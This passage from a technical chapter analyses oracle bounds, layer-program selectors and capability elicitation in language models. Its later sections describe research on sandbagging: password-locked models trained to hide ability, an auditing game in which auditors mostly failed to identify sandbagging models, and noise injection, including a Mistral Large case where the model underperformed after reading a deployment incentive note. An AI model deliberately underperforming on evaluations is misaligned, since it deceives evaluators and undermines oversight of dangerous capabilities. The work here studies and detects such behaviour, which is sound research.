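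Three of these edited programs each give one letter as the answer to most questions. Skipping layers 20–23 makes the model answer C on 76% of the questions, skipping 24–27 makes it answer F on 59%, and skipping 28–31 makes it answer A on 74%. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore replaced all four edited programs with the constant answers A, B, C and D. The default pass and these four letters scored 62.8%, slightly more than the predictor's five programs. Using A, C, F and H instead raised the score to 64.1%.

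This real model behaves like the four constant configurations from the chapter on chance. Training raised the oracle bound by spreading the guesses over different letters. No selector could turn these 19 points of headroom into accuracy without answering the questions itself, because choosing between a program that outputs C and one that outputs F is the same as choosing between C and F.

### Deciding layer by layer

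A selector can also make its decisions while the model is running. Dr.LLM, which Heakl and colleagues introduced in 2025, attaches a small router to each layer. The router uses the residual stream at that point to decide whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. Heakl and colleagues trained the routers on programs from a tree search, as Li and colleagues did. But the Dr.LLM search stops at the first correct program that is shorter than the best one so far, and it gives partial credit for answers on mathematics, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other searches.

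According to Štefánik and colleagues, routers of this kind gain on problems similar to their training data, but the gains don't carry over to other problems. Dr.LLM lost 0.85 points on average across eight benchmarks not included in its training, and 1.2 points outside mathematics, while saving some computation. When its developers gave the routers the state after the first layer instead of the current state, accuracy fell by another 4 to 9 points. The current state therefore contains information that helps with the decision but isn't available at the start, and the Program-of-Layers predictor has no access to this information.

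Better information still did not produce a gain on MMLU. Štefánik and colleagues trained Dr.LLM's routers on the same 490 questions as the other selectors. The routers averaged 62.3% across seven models, nearly four points below the default pass. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.8 points and Qwen3-8B lost 6.0. MindSkip, the skip-only router, did much worse, averaging 44.5%.

Li and colleagues also found Dr.LLM weaker than their own predictor at most difficulty levels. On the easiest mathematics questions, however, Dr.LLM scored 5.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 57.4% for the default pass. A router that always ran each layer once would have matched the default pass, so the low score may be due more to the training set-up or the answer format than to the limits of deciding layer by layer.

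### Choosing by worked examples

Štefánik and colleagues avoid training a network. They assume that a user has a few solved examples of the task, as people often include in a prompt anyway, and they prefer the program that makes the known answers most likely. For n examples, the score of a program π is

R(π) = (1/n) × Σ_i p_π(y_i | the other examples, x_i),

where x_i is the question in example i, y_i is its correct answer and p_π is the probability that the model assigns to that answer when it runs program π. Each example takes a turn as the question while the others serve as the prompt. Using a probability instead of a right or wrong mark makes better use of a small number of examples, because it shows how near each program came.

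The programs come from Li and colleagues' tree search, with this score as the reward and 300 trials per task. Here the search has the answers to the worked examples but, unlike in the oracle bounds, not the answer to the test question, so any success on that question is fair.

Used by itself, the best program for each MMLU subject beat the default pass on two of the seven models and did worse on the other five, by up to 13 points on Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search found programs that did well on the examples in most subjects but then failed on the test questions. Ten examples were evidently too few to show whether a program was good or had done well by chance.

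Štefánik and colleagues therefore added a second step, which compares the model's confidence in the answers. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

c(a) = (p(a_1) × p(a_2) × … × p(a_m))^(1/m),

for an answer of m tokens. Taking the root stops longer answers from looking less confident merely because they have more tokens. The simplest rule picks the answer with the highest confidence. A more cautious rule keeps one configuration's answer unless another's confidence is higher by some margin, which Štefánik and colleagues set on other subjects.

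The cautious rule gained 1.4 points on average and never lost more than 0.1 when the default pass was the starting point and the selected program was the only alternative. Most of that gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained 6.7 points. The other six models gained about half a point on average.

### Recovery on MMLU

The version with the best average starts with written reasoning and switches to another answer only when that answer has clearly higher confidence. It scored 71.2%, compared with 66.0% for the default pass and 81.6% for the question-by-question oracle described earlier. It therefore recovered (71.2 − 66.0) / (81.6 − 66.0), or one third, of the oracle's gain over the default pass.

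Much of that third doesn't depend on choosing between configurations, because always using written reasoning scores 69.2%, a recovery of 21%. The table gives the calculation for each model, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Default pass | Written reasoning | Confidence rule | Oracle | Recovery, confidence rule | Recovery, always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.2 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 53.0 | 30% | 18% |
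| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 77.4 | 46% | 48% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 61.8 | 55.4 | 62.7 | 78.3 | 5% | −39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 85.5 | 3% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 90.1 | 43% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 84.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 59% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.2 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 66% | 77% |

For the three models with the highest recoveries, always using written reasoning does slightly better than the rule. For Ministral-3 and Qwen3-8B, written reasoning hurts, and the rule helps mainly by avoiding it. The rule clearly beats both simple choices only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

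A simpler selector does almost as well as the confidence rule. If a user tested each model once and then always used the better of the default pass and written reasoning, the average would be 70.5%. This is slightly generous, since the better score is picked after seeing both. The confidence rule, which chooses separately for each question and can also use layer programs, scores 0.7 points higher, recovering about 6% of the headroom above 70.5%.

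Confidence is a poor guide for choosing a configuration, partly because the scores are hard to compare across configurations. The Gemma models give nearly all their answers a confidence of around 0.997, so differences between configurations carry little information. Llama-3.1-8B's scores are on different scales in different configurations, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most trustworthy. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that confidence can be used to block a bad switch but not to find the best configuration.

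Recovery depends as much on the choice of oracle as on the choice of selector. The earlier oracle that must use one configuration for a whole subject scores 74.2%. Against that bound, the same 5.2-point gain is a recovery of 63%. Both recovery figures are correct, but such a figure means little without a description of what the oracle could choose from and how often.

### Recovery on ARC-AGI

The selectors did much better on ARC-AGI. Štefánik and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 177 puzzles they had not used to develop the method, and used each puzzle's worked examples to choose programs for it. The default pass scored 27.1%. Using the single best program for each puzzle raised the score to 42.9%, gaining 34 puzzles and losing 6. A weighted vote over several programs, fitted to the same examples, scored 54.0%.

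Written reasoning was not an easy alternative here. On 60 of the puzzles, its best score was 35%, and giving the model more room to think reduced this to 30% and then 20%, because its chains of reasoning never ended.

The oracle scored 60.5%, so the vote's recovery is (54.0 − 27.1) / (60.5 − 27.1), or about 80%. The single program recovers 47%.

These figures are not comparable with the recovery of one third on MMLU, because the two oracles choose from different sets of candidates. The MMLU oracle chooses from three configurations, one of which is written reasoning. The ARC-AGI oracle chooses the best of the programs the search found, which had already done well on the puzzle's examples. Discarding weak candidates first lowers the bound and so raises the recovery. For example, if an oracle over all the programs tried had scored 90%, the vote's recovery would have been 43%, with no change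 to the selector or its score.

The 27-point gain doesn't depend on the oracle, and it is the strongest result in this chapter. Štefánik and colleagues obtained it on new puzzles by choosing a program for each puzzle without using the answer. A fixed preference for some position or letter would not explain why programs fitted to a puzzle's own examples do so well on that puzzle. The evidence is limited to one model, which had a low default score, and to answers chosen from a short list.

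Worked examples helped much more here than on MMLU, perhaps because the examples in an ARC-AGI puzzle follow exactly the same rule as the test question. A program that handles the examples well is therefore likely to handle the test question too. Two MMLU questions on the same subject may have little else in common. This explanation is a guess, but it matches the condition from the work on combinatorial solvers that a selector needs informative features of each problem.

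The effect of voting across programs also depends on the model. On MMLU, voting over 15 programs raised the same DeepSeek model's score from 24.2% to 41.2% but lowered Qwen3-8B's score below that of the default pass. Štefánik and colleagues recommend voting for weak models and choosing by confidence for strong ones.

### Weak selectors and unreachable bounds

When a selector recovers little, either it is a poor selector or the bound contains right answers that no selector of its kind could find. To separate these possibilities, consider the best selector that the available information allows. For each question, it picks the configuration with the highest probability of being right, given what it knows, so its expected score is

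(1/N) × Σ_i max_j P(configuration j is right on question i | available information).

In the earlier example, where each of five configurations has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, this selector scores 50% and the oracle 97%, so the selector's recovery cannot be higher than zero.

There is a good case that the selectors are at fault. The Program-of-Layers predictor is trained only on successful programs, although the search also records the failures. Its input is the question text, without the main model's internal state, which Dr.LLM's results suggest is useful. It also predicts each layer decision separately, which favours the default pass whenever the successful programs differ. Some of its candidate programs still give right answers. When Westerhoff and colleagues removed the default pass from the list for Qwen3-8B, at least one of the top five remaining programs was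 correct on 25.5% of the easiest questions that the default pass got wrong. On ARC-AGI, a different kind of selector found a large share of the correct answers that the default pass had missed.

But some of the headroom is certainly unreachable. The constant letters on MMLU-Pro are the clearest example, and in the earlier re-measurements up to half of an oracle's headroom disappeared on a second draw. Two teams trained the same predictor on different questions, and both times it learned to leave the layers unchanged, as a good learner would if the question text carried no usable information about which program would succeed. Attempts to force it to make other choices made more answers wrong than they corrected. If the predictor had merely been undertrained, at least some of the many loss functions, data treatments and settings that Westerhoff and colleagues tried should have improved it.

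Whether an oracle bound is reachable depends on what the selector can do. A selector that could solve the questions itself could reach any oracle bound by working out each answer and picking a program that outputs it. This would work even for the constant letters. High recovery would then be evidence of the selector's ability, and the main model would have contributed nothing. Similarly, a powerful probe can learn a task from its own training labels. This isn't much of a concern for the selectors discussed here, which are too small or too dependent on the main model's own probabilities. It would become a concern if someone used a stronger language model as the selector. A control that replaced the programs with constant or random answers would reveal the problem.

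When a selector recovers little of the headroom, an experimenter can narrow down the cause by re-measuring the headroom on fresh samples and dividing the selector's gain by the new figure. If half the headroom disappears, a selector that recovers 30% of the original headroom recovers 60% of what remains. The experimenter can then test whether the remaining gap comes from a lack of information by training the selector on failed programs as well as successful ones and giving it the model's internal states.

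## Evidence from training stages and from abilities hidden on purpose

The weak results of most selectors could mean that models have abilities nobody has learned to use, or that much of the headroom never reflected ability. Researchers can look for further evidence by testing one model at successive stages of training, or by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and seeing which methods recover it. Interpreting either kind of experiment requires a definition of what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show.

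### What counts as having an ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words into English may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not put a dictionary in the prompt. If a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

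The same definition works for layer programs if we replace "prompt" with "configuration". It then requires one configuration that succeeds on many questions, whereas an oracle bound may use a different configuration for each question. A hundred programs that each answer only one question correctly, a different one each time, can therefore produce a perfect oracle bound on a hundred questions, although none of them exhibits a capability. Choosing among them with the answer key also resembles putting the dictionary in the prompt, because the choice carries information about the answer.

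Succeeding on many questions may not show that a model has an ability, since it can be right for reasons unrelated to the task. Philosophers often analyse human abilities as what a person would succeed at if they tried. For a model, "trying" needs a substitute that doesn't assume intentions. One option is to require that the output change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The model then has the ability if, under some fixed conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where its output meets this requirement.

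In the invented search described earlier, the rescuing program made a six-layer model answer 12 instead of 15. If the question was 7 + 5, the experimenter can test the same program on 8 + 5 and then on "the sum of seven and five". If the program lets the model add, the model will answer 13 and then 12. If the model answers 12 both times, the program may only have switched it from one fixed answer to another. A program that works on one question but on no variant of it gives no evidence of an ability, because nothing shows that the model's answer depends on the question.

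How reliably a model must succeed depends on the purpose. An evaluator worried about malicious code may care about one working result in a thousand attempts if an attacker could test every attempt. For most other purposes, an ability that appears so rarely is of little use.

Some layer programs succeed across many questions. Štefánik and colleagues chose fixed programs using ARC-AGI training puzzles and ran them on the 177 unseen ones. Repeating layers 15 to 18 raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 27.1% to 44.6%, slightly more than the 42.9% from choosing a separate program for each puzzle. This is good evidence of an ability that the default pass doesn't show, but it is less clear what the ability consists of. The model has to solve each puzzle under three orderings of the options, so the program may help partly by making its choice depend less on their order.

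They also fitted one program to each of 113 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, using ten worked examples per task. The fitted programs scored 51.8% on new questions, compared with 42.5% for the default pass and 45.6% for the best fixed program. When they chose each task's program using another task's examples, the score fell to 42.5%, so the gain depended on matching the program to the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, choosing a program for each problem lowered the score from 16.0% to 10.7%. Štefánik and colleagues blame the measure they used to choose those programs, which favoured ones that raised the model's confidence without improving its answers.

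### OLMo-3 before and after post-training

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a vote over layer programs could outperform the default pass on MMLU for the OLMo-3 checkpoints. For each subject, they ran 15 searches, each with eight of the ten worked examples, and kept one program per search. They weighted each program's answer by how well it did on the two examples left out of its search. A second version of the vote also weighted answers by confidence. Neither version uses the answer to the test question, so a user who has the worked examples could get any gain.

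The table gives scores in per cent, with the better of the two votes. The gains are differences between the rounded scores.

| Checkpoint | Default pass | Vote | Gain | Median confidence of the default pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of main pre-training | 39.2 | 44.8 | +5.6 | 0.59 |
| 50% of main pre-training | 47.0 | 48.4 | +1.4 | 0.60 |
| End of main pre-training | 48.7 | 53.1 | +4.4 | 0.58 |
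| Base model | 53.3 | 59.2 | +5.9 | 0.75 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 59.9 | −0.3 | 0.97 |
| After preference training | 60.0 | 61.2 | +1.2 | 0.98 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1 | 59.5 | −0.6 | 0.99 |

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, trains the model to imitate example answers. At this stage, the vote's gain disappears and the model's confidence jumps. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that post-training removes the ability to select alternative computations but leaves the computations in place. They note that the transferable oracle stays well above the default pass at every stage. The fitted program's confidence is slightly higher than the default pass's in the base model and slightly lower after reinforcement learning.

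A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning may have taught the model to give by default many of the answers that the vote had previously supplied, in which case nothing became harder to select. The vote scored 59.2% with the base model and between 59.5% and 61.2% at later stages, while the default pass improved by seven points and caught up with it. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that post-training brings out an ability that layer programs could reach much earlier. One test would be to check whether the default pass now solves the questions that the base model solved only with the vote.

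Other results also fit poorly with the idea that saturated confidence prevents selection. Using confidence alone to choose between the default pass and one fitted program scored 1.1 to 1.4 points below the default pass at the last three checkpoints of main pre-training, but 0.1 to 0.7 points above it after post-training. Confidence was no better as a selector when it was less saturated, except in the base model, where it gained 1.9 points. The searches also don't show the default pass becoming steadily harder to beat. The searches selected the default pass over every other program in 42 of 49 subjects at the end of main pre-training, 19 in the base model, and 28 to 33 at the three post-training checkpoints.

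The vote's gain before post-training might come partly from voting itself. A model with a median confidence of 0.6 gives varied answers when sampled, so a majority vote over 15 ordinary samples could improve its score without any change to the layers. After fine-tuning, the samples would be nearly identical, and voting would help little. Štefánik and colleagues don't report a vote over ordinary samples for OLMo-3. They did test a vote whose 15 members all used programs from the ten best of a single search, and it never beat the default pass. This suggests that variety among the programs matters, but it doesn't show that layer programs provide more useful variety than sampling.

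The gain dips to 1.4 points halfway through pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of it as essentially constant. Sampling error could explain some of the dip. If one method is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 980 questions, the standard error of each gain is about 1.4 points. Gains of five or six points are then clearly above zero, but the gains halfway through pre-training and after preference training are not.

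The evidence for a change at fine-tuning comes only from OLMo-3. Štefánik and colleagues ran no vote on SmolLM3, where a single fitted program clearly helped only when the default pass had trouble with the answer format. They also changed OLMo-3's prompt at the same point in training, from plain worked examples for the base checkpoints to a chat template for the post-trained ones. The same kind of vote had its largest success on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been post-trained, so post-training doesn't always remove the gain.

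### Password-locked models

A method for finding a model's hidden ability is hard to evaluate when nobody knows how much ability is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding a known amount. They fine-tune a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would find. They then try to recover the difference without the password.

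For programming problems, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model, whenever the password was missing. They did the same for competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and explanations of mistakes in code. In the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

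One demonstration can't have taught the model to solve thousands of unrelated programming problems, so recovery from so little data is strong evidence that the ability was already there. The experimenter in the fine-tuning study supplies one solution and then scores the resulting model on separate questions. An oracle bound has no similar limit on outside information, because the oracle uses the answer key for every question it scores.

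Fine-tuning on one category of mathematics problem also unlocked the others, often even when the categories had different passwords. Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective. Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama-7B, another weak model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often remained far below their score with the password. A model can therefore improve moderately after fine-tuning while much of its ability stays hidden.

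Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark the model's own answers as right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model sometimes gave good answers. On mathematics, a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Training failed even though the password proved that the model had the ability, so unsuccessful training isn't evidence that a model lacks one.

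Abilities that were not hidden on purpose may be harder to recover than these. Training often locked these models quite superficially, and the strong behaviour remained easy to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models on a toy task that involves applying sequences of simple functions. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, though they did eventually unlock.

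Greenblatt and colleagues report that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning to bring out capabilities during safety evaluations. One such evaluation fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Because weak demonstrations often failed to bring out a model's full ability in their experiments, they argue that such a test is weaker evidence that a dangerous capability is absent.

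In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, and a team of auditors tried to identify them. In the first phase, the auditors relied too heavily on reading transcripts and changing prompts, and classified only one of five models correctly. Ordinary results often looked suspicious because the other team had also taught the models distracting behaviours. In the second phase, training on a single demonstration sharply raised one model's scores, which revealed that it was a sandbagger the auditors had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

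### Adding noise to a model's weights

Researchers can search for hidden ability without demonstrations by adding noise to a model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reason that random changes to the weights will sometimes disrupt deliberate underperformance before they damage the underlying ability. They tested models prompted to fail, password-locked models and a model with an incentive to do badly.

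They added noise at 100 increasing strengths, with five random seeds, and calculated

improvement ratio = best benchmark score with noise / score without noise.

Each noised model answers the whole benchmark, and the experimenter picks the best one once, for all questions. With about 500 candidates, this choice can convey at most nine bits of information about the answer key. An oracle that chose among the same models separately for each question could use up to nine bits per question.

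Choosing the best of 500 scores still inflates the result somewhat by chance. If every noised model had a true accuracy of 50% on a 100-question test, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 65%, a ratio of 1.3. Real noised models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. In Tice and colleagues' results, ordinary models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier trained on the ratios distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

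Random guessing can also produce a high ratio when the starting score is below chance. The highest ratio, 10.3, came from Phi-3-medium, which was instructed to answer school science questions incorrectly. Since no score can exceed 100%, its score without noise must have been below 10%. On four-option questions, noise that only stopped the model from following the instruction and left it guessing would raise the score to 25%, giving a ratio above 2.5. The ratio alone therefore shows that something was suppressing the score, but not how much knowledge the noise recovered.

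Results on GSM8K are better evidence of recovered ability because its answers are hard to guess. In one experiment, Mistral Large was told to do its best but also found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noised versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. If noised models still had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the probability that at least one of 500 independent models would solve all 30 would be about 0.3%. The sample is small, but selecting the luckiest of many models is unlikely to explain the perfect scores.

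Tice and colleagues argue that an evaluator could recognise sandbagging from the rise in scores, without comparing the model to an ordinary one. Their argument assumes that noise never substantially improves a model that is already showing its true capabilities. They added the method to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, so that outside evaluators can use it.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, challenge this assumption. They added noise to ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often the score rose by at least a chosen margin m:

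density(m) = P(score with noise ≥ original score + m).

The density increased with model size for each margin they tested. A noised model that did better on one task often did worse on others. They conclude that large pre-trained models are surrounded by many specialised variants, close enough to be reached by random changes.

Gan and Isola use these variants by scoring randomly noised models on a small training set, keeping the best and combining their answers to test questions by vote. With 50 models, this mostly matched or outperformed standard post-training methods with the same amount of training computation. The gains came partly from better reasoning and partly from better answer formatting. The test answers aren't used to choose the models, so the gains are real improvements in test accuracy, unlike an oracle bound. But the gains also mean that a higher score after adding noise isn't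 enough to show that a model was sandbagging.

The method closely resembles Štefánik and colleagues' vote, but uses random changes to the weights instead of changes to the layers. In both cases, the experimenter makes many variants, chooses among them using solved examples and combines their answers. Some of the gain from layer programs may therefore have little to do with skipping or repeating layers. A direct comparison would need to use the same number of candidates and the same solved examples for both methods.

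### Testing an oracle bound on a planted ability

Experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues show that fine-tuning and noise can recover an ability hidden on purpose. Neither group calculated an oracle bound by choosing a configuration separately for each question in its main experiments, so the results don't show whether the size of such a bound indicates how much ability a model is hiding.

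Experimenters could use password-locked models to test how much of an oracle bound reflects hidden ability. Suppose a locked model solves 20% of a set of problems without the password and 60% with it. If a search over layer programs gives an oracle bound of 85%, at least 25 points of that bound come from problems the model does not solve even with the password. The experimenters could also look at the problems the model fails without the password, and check whether the programs mainly solve the ones that the password unlocks. If the programs solved the others just as often, that would suggest they produce varied answers without unlocking hidden ability.

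The test would also need a model without the hidden ability for comparison. The weak model that the locked one imitates is a natural choice, because both should behave similarly by default. Searching both models with the same programs is difficult if they have different numbers of layers. In that case, the experimenter could train another copy of the strong architecture only on the weak model's kind of data. If this copy's headroom were as large as the locked model's, a high oracle bound would be poor evidence of hidden ability.

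### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known argument from an oracle bound to hidden ability relies on random sampling rather than changes to a model's layers. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained this way did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts per question, but the base models solved more questions at least once when given many attempts (higher pass@k at large k). The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models, and that training only made it more likely to appear. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, could add new reasoning patterns.

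A base model can overtake a trained model as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each question on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the base model scores 10% and the trained model 80%. The base model reaches 81% with 16 attempts and almost 100% with 100, while the trained model remains at 80%. The base model therefore has the higher oracle bound, even though training has made the model far more useful.

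Whether the base model can solve those extra questions depends on how it gets the right answers. If flawed reasoning leads it to the right number 1% of the time, 256 attempts will produce at least one correct answer on 92% of questions. The inference from pass@k to reasoning ability therefore has the same weakness as the inference from layer programs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addresses this with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model checks each chain of reasoning several times, and the paper reports separate results for requiring approval from at least one check, from most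 checks, and from all of them. Manual inspection confirmed that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so ordinary pass@k can overstate how many questions the base model can reason through.

Lucky answers still inflate the stricter measure when K is large, because the checking model makes mistakes. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 1% of attempts, and the checker wrongly approves 5% of those. With 1,000 attempts per question, the checker would approve at least one flawed success on 39% of questions. Requiring several checks to agree reduces the problem only if they don't all make the same mistake. The method also can't be applied to most of the layer-program results, because those models gave answers without written reasoning. The closer equivalent for those results would be to vary the question, as in the addition example.

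The OLMo-3 checkpoints show a similar crossing with layer programs. Between the base model and the end of post-training, the default score rises while the hindsight oracle score falls. But the post-trained model scores slightly higher on the transferable oracle, so the base model's higher hindsight score came from successes that were less likely to repeat.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond what its base model can do when training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. In Greenblatt and colleagues' work with locked models, reinforcement learning could strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produced one. A curriculum might therefore help partly because easier problems could give the model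 early successes to learn from. But success after such training would not by itself show that the ability was new, since reinforcement learning also brought out abilities that the locked models had from the beginning.
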